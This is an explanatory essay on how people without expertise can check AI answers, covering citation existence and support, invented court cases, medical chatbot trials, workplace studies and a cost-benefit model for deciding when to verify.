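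A security proof can have limits that someone who sees only the word "verified" wouldn't know about. Suppose an AI proves that a program for reading uploaded files can't crash with a memory error on any file up to one megabyte. The proof covers every such file, which no amount of testing could do, but it doesn't cover larger files or faults unrelated to memory.

A proof may also be about a model of the program rather than the program. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud division verifies Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. Then they run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proofs cover every input to the model, but only these tests connect the model to the production code. The two could still behave differently on an input that nobody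 tried.

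## What does looking up a source tell a person new to the subject?

Most AI answers don't come with a program to run or a formal proof to check, but many come with links, which even a person who knows nothing about the subject can open. A link looks like a certificate because it comes with the answer and seems to offer a quick way to confirm it. How much it confirms depends on what the person asks about it.

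*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and plans. The last of these combines two questions that take very different amounts of knowledge, so it helps to split it. A person can then ask whether a source:

1. exists
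2. says what the AI claims
3. is reliable
4. settles the question once everything else relevant is counted

### One citation, four questions

Suppose the person with the supply contract lives in the United States, and the AI says their deposit is safe because of section 507(a)(7) of the Bankruptcy Code. They type the number into a search engine and find the section on several websites within a minute. That answers the first question without any legal knowledge.

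Next they read the section, which moves some deposits ahead of most other unsecured debts, but only up to a few thousand dollars, and only for individuals buying something for "personal, family, or household use". If the contract is for a restaurant's flour, the section doesn't apply and the AI was wrong. The wording is dense, but a careful reader with no legal training could notice this.

The third question is easy to answer here because a statute is the law itself. The dollar limit changes every three years, though, so an old copy would give the wrong figure. If the AI had cited a blog post from a debt-relief company, the person would have had to find out who runs the company and what it sells.

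Suppose instead that the contract is for cabinets in the person's own kitchen, so the section does apply. They still may not get their money back, because the section only ranks their claim ahead of some others. A bank that lent money against the supplier's stock and equipment gets paid out of those first, which may leave nothing for the person. But if the supplier held the deposit in trust, the person could probably recover all of it. Neither possibility appears in section 507(a)(7), so the person would need to know some insolvency law to ask about them.

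### Sources that don't exist

AI models often invent references when they write from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. In 55% of responses, the models named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21% of the references it gave were invented.

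These rates may be somewhat higher than in ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself made up and had been published anyway, so perhaps no real paper fitted the gap well. AI agents, which can use tools while they work, seem to do much better. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found that almost all their citations existed. The exception was one model, GLM-5.1, which mostly made up the registration numbers of clinical trials.

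A novice can catch an invented paper by searching for its title, but checking only that a citation's identifier exists can miss most bad citations. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested models on questions about rare neuromuscular diseases and prompted them for identifiers from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 identifiers, of which 34 matched no paper and 455 belonged to papers in unrelated specialties. A novice who checked only whether each identifier led to a paper would have caught 34 of the 489 bad ones, or 7%. One who also read the titles would have caught nearly all of them, because seeing that a paper on teeth isn't about muscles takes no medical training.

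A novice who took any wrong detail as proof of a fake would also reject many real papers. When the models in Topaz's test named a real paper with a working identifier, they got the list of authors right only 52% of the time. When they got it wrong, they usually kept the first author and invented the rest.

Vague references take longer to look up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to give only an author and a year, and a PubMed search for one of these, "Wolfe et al., 2016", returned more than 600 papers. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* estimates that sorting out such a reference takes two to five minutes per claim, so an answer with 20 of them could take over an hour and a half to check.

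Researchers could easily make these checks on their own papers, but many evidently don't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented.

### Why invented cases still reach courts

Checking that a court case exists takes no legal training either. CourtListener, a website run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has a free tool that finds a case from its citation, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Even so, courts keep receiving citations to invented cases.

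The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers relied on ChatGPT and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Readers therefore need to check an answer using something other than the AI that gave it.

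For a few days afterwards, even a search of the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, could have misled people. The judge attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both databases automatically copied in its full text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. They soon removed the fake opinion and now put warnings on rulings that discuss invented cases.

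Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It held 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025, when Bloomberg Law published *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The total was 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

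The number of new cases may now be falling. In February 2026 a US appeals court, the Fifth Circuit (2026), wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating", but Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the drop mainly to better AI models and tools. Some of it could also be due to recent decisions being slow to reach the database. The database can include only inventions that a court noticed and wrote about, though Charlotin doesn't think it misses that many.

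Most of the cases come from people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers. In the United States, self-represented people accounted for about 60% of cases and lawyers for about 40% in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that a self-represented litigant in New York told the court he lacked access to specialised legal tools. Lawyers do have access to such tools, and they know what a case citation is for. Their share of the cases suggests that invented citations get through mostly because people don't look them up, rather than because looking them up is hard. Many other AI users don't check sources either. Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

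### Real sources that don't support the claim

AI that searches the web usually cites pages that exist, but those pages often don't back up what it says. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a tool, SourceCheckup, and used it to check 58,000 pairs of medical statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

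Audits of other tools found similar problems. *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors* describes DeepTRACE, an audit led by Pranav Narayanan Venkit at Salesforce that put 303 questions to AI search and research tools. In search modes, between a quarter and nearly half of the claims were unsupported. For one "deep research" tool, which writes long reports, 97.5% of claims were unsupported.

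The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists grade 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of four AI assistants. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, such as a missing source or one that didn't support the claim. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other three assistants. The BBC had run a smaller version of the test a few months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a serious problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% on the BBC's own questions.

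These figures are from 2025, and newer tools probably do better, but the problem remains. In *OpenBioRQ*, published in June 2026, an AI judge assessed 4,649 citations to real papers and rated 37% as fully supporting the claim, 47% as partly supporting it and 16% as pointing to the wrong paper. A second AI judge rated 11% as pointing to the wrong paper.

Novices can probably spot many citations to the wrong source. In one of the EBU's examples, Gemini answered a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It credited Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*, and anyone who followed the link could have discovered that the video contained none of the information in the answer.

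Partial support is harder to notice, and it was the largest group in *OpenBioRQ*. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in men over 60, and the AI cites it for the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure. A careful reader who knows no medicine can see the difference if the paper states the restriction plainly. They may miss it if the restriction is in a statistical table or an unfamiliar term.

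A bad citation also doesn't show that the answer is wrong. *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and giving an answer that was otherwise poorly grounded. A person who finds a bad citation learns only that they need another source.

### When the source is a court case

Legal examples show that reading the source doesn't always help. The UNC Law Library cites Magesh and colleagues (2025), who tested legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering and found that the tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a real source that didn't support its claim.

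Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains why lawyers miss misrepresentations of real cases. The case turns up in a database search, and a quick skim may confirm that it involves a related area of law. Charlotin lists seven misrepresentations of case law and ten fabrications in the *Mata* filing.

A novice can go wrong even after reading closely. A real judgment might contain the sentence "a customer's deposit remains the customer's property until the goods arrive". Someone who searches the text for "deposit" will find it and conclude that the AI was right. But judges usually set out both sides' arguments before deciding, and this sentence could be the judge's summary of the argument that lost. It could also come from a judge who disagreed with the majority, or be a passing remark that later courts needn't follow. The person with the contract doesn't know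 how judgments are put together, so they can't tell which of these they are reading.

So the second question takes little knowledge to answer when the source is a news report or an official web page, and much more when experts wrote it for other experts. Asking the AI to quote the exact passage would save time but wouldn't remove the need for that knowledge, because the quotation in the example above is accurate.

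### Is the source reliable?

For court cases, lawyers have made it possible to answer much of this question with another search. A later court may have overturned a decision, and services called citators track which decisions no longer stand. Like an answer key, a citator provides expert knowledge prepared in advance. Hicks explains that the established citators come with paid research subscriptions, and that Free Law Project is still building a free one.

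Most subjects have no citator, the tool lawyers use to check whether a case is still good law. Gemini's answer about Musk relied on a Radio France segment that was satire, so even a trustworthy broadcaster was a bad source for that question. Chatbots have also cited Russian propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).

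Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) tested the usual advice to search online for more about a story you doubt in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, published in *Nature*. In five experiments, Americans judged whether news articles were true, and the researchers compared their answers with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before judging. This group was about 19% more likely, in relative terms, to believe a false article than the group that wasn't encouraged to search. If 30 in 100 people would have believed the article without the encouragement, about 36 would believe it with the encouragement.

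People's search results are part of the explanation. A later experiment recorded them with a browser extension, and the increase in belief was concentrated among people who got low-quality results. When a false story is new, reliable outlets may not have covered it yet, so a search can turn up mostly other unreliable sites repeating it. People who pasted the article's headline or address into the search engine were especially likely to get such results. It must have looked to them as though several sources agreed, which is Goldman's problem of the expert with many followers.

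AI may have changed this somewhat. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. We don't know whether using chatbots would reverse Aslett's result, because NPR and NewsGuard tested the answers and not what readers came to believe.

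A better way to search is to look up the publisher instead of the story. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. One task was to compare the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that had split from it over adoption by gay couples. The fact-checkers left each site almost immediately to see what others said about the organisation, and quickly worked out which was the main professional body. Many of the historians and most of the students failed to work this out because they stayed on the sites, where both groups looked respectable.

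The historians judge sources for a living, so the fact-checkers' advantage came from a habit, not more education. Wineburg and McGrew call this habit lateral reading, and it can be taught quickly. In a later study of 499 American high-school students, those who had six lessons of about 50 minutes each improved more at judging online sources than those who had their usual classes.

This is consistent with Aslett's finding because a false story may be a few hours old, while the organisation behind it has often existed long enough for others to have written about it. Lateral reading works less well on a new website or an unknown author. It also can't show whether a study in a respected journal is weak, because judging that takes someone who can read the study.

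### Everything else that matters

Most novices can't answer the fourth question because they would have to establish that nothing else changes the answer, and a source won't usually list everything that could.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives a more everyday example of the problem. The British fact-checking charity repeatedly put 22 questions to leading chatbots over ten weeks. Where rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several chatbots presented one nation's rule as though it applied to all of them. An official page on prescription charges in England, for instance, is real, clear and reliable, but it would mislead someone in Scotland, where prescriptions are free. A person who has just moved there may not know to ask whether the rules are different.

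An AI may also find only some of the relevant sources. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) compared the studies that chatbots found with those in 20 Cochrane reviews, which try to gather all the good evidence on a medical question. The chatbots were more likely to find a study if it was large. Preferring large studies is sensible when there is time for only a few, but opening every link would not show a novice what was missing.

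Good support for an answer can even make people less careful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered questions with help from an AI that cited its sources. Their final answers were right 88% of the time when most of the doctors rating a question thought at least one citation supported the AI's answer, compared with 66% when they didn't. Support is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but when the AI was wrong, the doctors resisted its advice less if they thought a citation supported it. They also knew far more medicine than a patient would, which gave them more grounds to resist.

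A novice working alone can therefore nearly always find out whether a source exists. If the source is in plain language, they can often tell whether it says what the AI claims. After a few lessons, they can usually find out who is behind it. They can answer the fourth question mainly when the source itself decides the matter, as a museum decides its own opening hours.

Sometimes a novice can also find a source that summarizes the evidence. Someone who asks whether a supplement prevents colds can look for a Cochrane review and compare its conclusion with the AI's, which is much easier than weighing the trials themselves. They still have to trust the reviewers, but lateral reading can help them decide whether to. Nobody has published a review of one person's supply contract, so someone with a question about the deposit would still have to pay a lawyer.

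## Where does judging an answer take the same knowledge as giving it?

None of the checks so far settles the question about the deposit. The client has no program to run and no theorem to prove, and the statute they looked up doesn't list everything else that matters. The common label "hard to verify" covers at least five reasons why an easy check can be missing, and some of them do a novice much more harm than others.

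### Five reasons a cheap check can be missing

Some answers have no agreed standard. No test can show that an AI's draft of a wedding toast is the right one, but this does a novice little harm, because they know the couple and can go by their own taste. Novices run into trouble when specialists share a standard that the novices don't know. Someone who has never applied for a research grant can't tell whether reviewers will like the AI's draft, even if they know that they like it themselves.

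Other answers have a clear standard, but the result comes late or never. Anyone can judge a pension plan in thirty years by looking at the balance, just as anyone in Santa Fe can see whether Goldman's eclipse happens. That doesn't help someone choosing a plan today. If the client takes the AI's advice not to sue the supplier, nobody will learn what a court would have awarded. Even a quick result can mislead when many things affect it. For example, a shop's sales might rise after a price cut because the weather improved. Wei lists agreement on what is right, fast checking and low noise among the things that make a task easy to verify.

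An answer can also leave out something important even when every sentence in it is true. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a 2026 test of six chatbots on chronic cough. Their accuracy averaged about 80%, but they overlooked significant clinical information in every case. Some blood-pressure tablets cause coughing, for example, and a patient who doesn't know this won't notice when an answer leaves them out. The non-programmers who judged data analyses also had trouble noticing missing variables.

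Sometimes the question leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. Suppose the supplier keeps customers' deposits in a separate account, and the client knows this but thinks it is just bookkeeping. The client doesn't mention it to the AI, which gives a sound answer about ordinary deposits. The client could check every word of that answer and still be misled about their own deposit.

Finally, the novice may be unable to read the output. An English speaker who asks an AI for a letter to a landlord in Ljubljana can have a second AI translate it back, which would reveal a wrong date or a missing paragraph. But Slovenian has a familiar and a polite word for "you", and both translate into English as "you", so the letter could be rude even if the English version looks fine. A person who can read Slovenian but couldn't have written the letter would notice immediately, so this check takes less knowledge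 than the answer did, but more than the novice has.

A friend can fix the letter, and the pension question will be resolved with time. The two kinds of omission are closest to the double curse, because a large part of expertise is knowing what to ask about. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted.

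### People asking chatbots about symptoms

An Oxford-led trial shows how much can go wrong when patients have to decide what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge.

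When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, but was clearly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of getting one right.

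Out of 100 cases, the models alone would name a relevant condition in about 95. When people described the cases to the models in their own words, a relevant condition appeared in about 69 of the transcripts but in fewer than 35 of the people's final answers. More than half of the drop therefore came after a relevant condition had appeared on the person's screen.

The earlier part of the loss came partly from people leaving out details. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the person's first message gave the model only some of the information it needed, and they mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and neither could see the other's answer.

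People were also poor at choosing among the conditions the AI suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. When asked to justify a choice, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

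Another participant came up with a check that takes no medical knowledge. They held back a piece of information and later used it to test the conditions the AI had suggested, much as the shop owner can hold back a test order. But the AI has less information in the meantime, which could be dangerous if the withheld fact is the urgent one.

The participants weren't actually ill, and the models date from 2024. A current model would probably put the right condition first more often and list fewer wrong ones, but its answers would still depend on what people told it.

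### Judging a medical answer by reading it

In the Oxford trial, people had to describe a case as well as judge the reply. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing judging alone. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors then sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy.

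In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers as invalid, along with 5% of the high-accuracy ones and 19% of the doctors'. They were about equally willing to follow the advice in all three groups.

One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix a patient's subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 answered that it might, but that this was "not guaranteed". The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer is cautiously worded, and a reader who didn't know what subcutaneous emphysema was would have no reason to suspect it was wrong.

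The title of Shekar's paper slightly overstates its results. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the doctors had rated only "maybe", so some were probably incomplete rather than wrong. The doctors' replies were short forum posts, which readers found harder to understand. When six other doctors rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing which was which, they found no significant difference in overall accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that people accepted nearly all the weak AI answers, but not that they prefer bad advice to good.

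Results with a later model were no more encouraging. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Zada and colleagues had experts and non-experts rate 94 ChatGPT-4 answers to vague, incomplete descriptions of symptoms. The two groups agreed on only 34% of the answers.

### Can the AI ask for what the patient leaves out?

Like a doctor, an AI can ask patients questions instead of expecting them to know which facts matter. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to one of five versions of an AI based on Google's Gemini. In the basic version, the user led the conversation. The other four drew out more information by asking either the questions doctors learn in training or questions the AI chose itself.

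Some participants later reported a clinician's diagnosis, and the researchers counted the AI as right if that diagnosis was among its five suggestions. The four versions that drew out more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the basic one. Letting the AI choose its own questions worked about as well as giving it the doctors' list. Clinicians who read the same conversations and made their own lists of diagnoses were right less often than the AI.

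This is good evidence that an AI can make up for much of what a novice doesn't know to mention. But Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list, not what people concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, people did badly with lists of about two conditions, and a list of five would give them more to choose from. The basic version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model.

More recent models don't always ask first. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues gave three of them, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, four scripted conversations that open with a vague complaint. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one script, the patient says they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. All three models replied with home-care advice and warning signs, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medicines. The patient later turns out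 to have diabetes and to have skipped their insulin, which can be an emergency.

The models did better when the patient sounded worried or revealed a risk. When the opening message was "chest hurt", all three began with emergency warnings and asked questions. When a patient announced a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep instead of seeking help, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 cases. So their difficulty is with danger that the patient hasn't noticed.

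Hua's team then added a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions before giving any advice. With it, none of the 12 conversations opened with home care, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply. This was a demonstration in which each model ran four scripts once per condition, so the exact numbers mean little. The team also cites a study in which ChatGPT Health often made less urgent recommendations in borderline cases if family or friends played down the symptoms. A novice who misjudges the symptoms and describes them that way can therefore get advice that repeats the mistake.

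A different approach is to leave the judging to a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial, offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app, in which an AI helped people prepare for an appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with two specially designed versions as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's situation than those with a plain chatbot. Medical safety was similarly high for all of them. People who used the special versions also more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. They could feel prepared without being so, but someone with medical training sees them before any treatment begins.

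A trial in China, listed by Veeva, may provide better evidence on current models. It compares how well laypeople using DeepSeek and laypeople using an ordinary search engine identify common illnesses and decide what to do about them.

### Business advice in Kenya

A business owner who takes an AI's advice may never find out whether it was good, whereas a patient may later get a firm diagnosis. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They randomly gave some an AI business assistant based on GPT-4 and the others a standard business guide. In the version later published in a journal, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they could not show that the assistant changed results on average.

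With the assistant, entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the experiment did just over 15% better, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Otis and colleagues examined the conversations and found that the two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice. The groups differed in which advice they chose and how they put it into practice.

Suppose an AI advises the owner of a food stall to cut prices, advertise, open earlier or add a new dish. Each of these would make sense for some stalls. Cutting prices works if customers are choosing between this stall and a cheaper one, but if they come because it is next to the bus stop, the owner only loses money. An owner who knows their customers well can reject the bad suggestion in seconds, but one who doesn't would have to try it, and if sales changed, they couldn't be sure why.

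This fits the double curse well, since the people who were better at running a business without AI also made better use of its advice. But their choice of advice may not fully explain the difference. A successful owner probably has more money and time to carry out a good idea, and a struggling one may carry it out badly even after choosing well. The figures for each group are also less certain than a result for all 640 people would be.

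The weak performers are more worrying because they seem to have done worse with the assistant than they would have with the standard guide. Each suggestion may have been reasonable in general, so fact-checking or a more accurate AI would not necessarily have helped. The AI would have needed more information about the business, and the owner would have had to know what to tell it.

### Doing a specialist's work

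Companies often hope that AI will let employees take on work outside their own field. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested this in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, where consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did data-science tasks with or without AI.

In one task, the consultants had to find and correct mistakes in statistical analyses by ChatGPT. According to BCG, those with AI scored 20 percentage points higher than those without it and 12 points below professional data scientists, so AI closed about five eighths of the gap.

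This is an exception to the pattern so far, because people with little training in statistics became much better at judging statistical output. But the knowledge came from the AI, and they didn't keep it. Fortune (2024) reports that consultants who had used AI did no better than their colleagues on a later knowledge test without it. The researchers therefore compare AI to an exoskeleton, which lets someone lift a heavy weight without making them stronger. If the AI misses a mistake, the consultant has no other way to catch it. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's own research arm, warns that employees may lack the knowledge to check their work.

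A novice can check some data science work but not all of it. Anyone can see whether code that merges two spreadsheets runs, and can count the rows afterwards. A model that predicts sales can be tested on months that the AI hasn't seen. But judging whether a statistical test suits the data takes knowledge of statistics, since the wrong test also produces a number.

Writing has fewer checks of this kind. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at IG, a large UK trading company. According to Fortune (2026), the participants were web analysts who regularly write articles for the company's site, marketing specialists who do related work, and data scientists and software developers whose jobs are unrelated to writing. Each person outlined an article and then wrote it, some with the company's AI tools and some without.

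The researchers found that AI could no longer close the gap between specialists and outsiders beyond a point they call a wall. An outline is short, and a newcomer can compare its headings and keywords with those of articles already on the site. With a finished article, the newcomer has far more to judge, including whether the tone is right and whether a customer would keep reading. A software developer has no program that can test whether a paragraph is dull, and readership figures arrive only after publication.

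The American Association for Physician Leadership quotes Vendraminelli as saying that "AI can only take people so far" and that no technology can substitute for expertise. That seems too strong as a general rule. People hit the wall where they did partly because they had to improve what the AI gave them. If an AI could write an article that a web analyst would publish unchanged, a developer could publish it too, without being any better at judging articles.

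### Why novices often gain the most

Several well-known workplace studies have found that the least skilled or least experienced people gain the most from AI, which seems to count against the claim that they are the worst at judging its answers.

A person can gain a lot from an AI without judging its answers. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right. A novice who would have got 30 right alone gains 50 by copying every answer, while a specialist who would have got 75 right gains only 5. The novice gains more because they started lower. If the AI gets only 20 right, the same novice loses 10 by copying it. The specialist can avoid most of the loss by rejecting answers that look wrong, but the novice doesn't know enough to do that.

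*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial that fits this explanation. Among 68 students, those with an AI got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with AI chose the right diagnosis and none of the others did. The students with AI couldn't have recognised the disease from their own experience, so most of them must have taken the diagnosis from the AI. The students in the trial had studied for a median of eight semesters, so they knew more than the public about how to describe a case and read the reply.

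The studies had different results even though most of the participants had little to check an answer against:

| Study and task | What could have exposed a bad answer | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues: assessing symptoms | Almost nothing during the task | Worse than controls at naming conditions |
| Otis and colleagues: running a business | Sales, which are slow and noisy | Weak performers did about 8% worse |
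| Vendraminelli and colleagues: writing web articles | Readers' reactions, after publication | Helped outsiders only up to a point |
| Wiles and colleagues: correcting statistics | Recalculation, for errors of arithmetic | 20 points better than without AI |
| *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*: diagnosis | Almost nothing during the task | 77.5% right, against 32.4% without AI |

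Feedback can't explain the large gains in the last two rows. More likely, the AI's advice was already good when it reached people, so they could copy it. Members of the public in the Oxford trial couldn't do that, because they had often given the AI only some of the facts and it had replied with two or three possibilities, most of them wrong. In Kenya, entrepreneurs couldn't carry out every suggestion at once, and some suggestions would have hurt the business.

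In other jobs, novices can judge an answer largely from feedback. When an AI suggests replies to a new customer-support agent, the customer usually says within minutes whether the problem is fixed. The agent needs no technical knowledge to judge the result this way, and can try something else if the problem remains. Since the AI's suggestions are also fairly reliable, large gains for novices are unsurprising.

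These gains are real, but they show that following AI helps where the AI is reliable, not that novices can tell good advice from bad. A novice may not know where the AI is reliable. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers at BCG, found that AI improved people's work on some tasks and made it worse on others that seemed about equally difficult. A novice has even less chance of guessing which kind of task they have.

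## Do people run the checks they have?

The lawyers who filed invented court cases could have looked each one up in about a minute, but they didn't. People don't always run a check, even when it's quick. Skipping one is sometimes reasonable, though, because checking takes time and many answers are right.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth running when the chance that the answer is wrong (*p*), times the chance that the check catches the error (*c*), times the loss this avoids (*L*), is greater than the cost of the check (*k*):

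*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that they have 60 days to return a $60 pair of shoes, and they plan to decide next month. Suppose also that 5% of such answers are wrong, that reading the shop's returns page would reveal 90% of the wrong ones, and that acting on a wrong answer would cost the full $60. Reading the page then saves 0.05 × 0.9 × $60, or $2.70 on average. If it takes four minutes and they value their time at $20 an hour, it costs $1.33, so they should read it. (This leaves out the cost of false alarms, which matters when a check often rejects right answers.)

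In practice the shopper has to guess all four numbers, and one bad guess can be enough to make them skip a check that was worth running:

| What the shopper misjudges | True value | Their guess | What the check seems to save | What it seems to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | $2.70 | $1.33 |
| Chance of an error | 5% | 1% | $0.54 | $1.33 |
| Chance of catching it | 90% | 40% | $1.20 | $1.33 |
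| Loss avoided | $60 | $20 | $0.90 | $1.33 |
| Time the check takes | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | $2.70 | $3.33 |

Novices have particular trouble with these guesses. If right and wrong answers look alike to them, they can't estimate the chance of an error from the answer. They may underestimate the harm an error could do because they don't know what can go wrong, like a patient who doesn't realise that a sudden, severe headache can be an emergency. They may also overestimate how hard it is to check because they have never heard of a tool like CourtListener.

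Overestimating the chance that a check will catch an error does a different kind of harm. If the shopper only asks the chatbot whether it is sure, and this exposes 10% of its mistakes, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 5% to about 4.5%. Reading the returns page would have cut it to about 0.5%. A shopper who thinks the two checks are equally good will feel as safe after asking the chatbot as after reading the page.

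The model also implies that people should check less as AI improves. If only 2% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, reading the page saves $1.08 on average but costs about $1.33. Over 1,000 answers, a shopper who always checks the older chatbot catches 45 of its 50 errors and acts on the other 5, while a shopper who never checks the newer one acts on all 20 of its errors. The second shopper still saves money, because the 15 extra mistakes cost $900 and the checks would have cost about $1,330. But if each mistake cost $600 and the shopper didn't realise, they would lose far more than they saved by not checking.

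### What people say they do

Most people say they check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. One question asked people to describe in their own words whether they check AI output and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they rarely or never check.

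Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with other sources. Others may do this without having mentioned it, but some meant a different kind of checking, such as reading for grammar and tone, which can improve a letter but won't reveal factual errors.

About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. (Some of them are probably also among the 75%.) This saves time, but it takes knowledge to notice that an answer looks wrong. If the members of the public in the HealthTap experiment had looked up only the answers they rejected, they would have caught at most 13% of the weaker AI answers, even with a perfect source. Kelley and colleagues warn that people with this habit may skip checking when the errors are hard to spot.

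One respondent had a better rule for a novice, which was to always look up the answer unless they knew the subject well enough to judge it.

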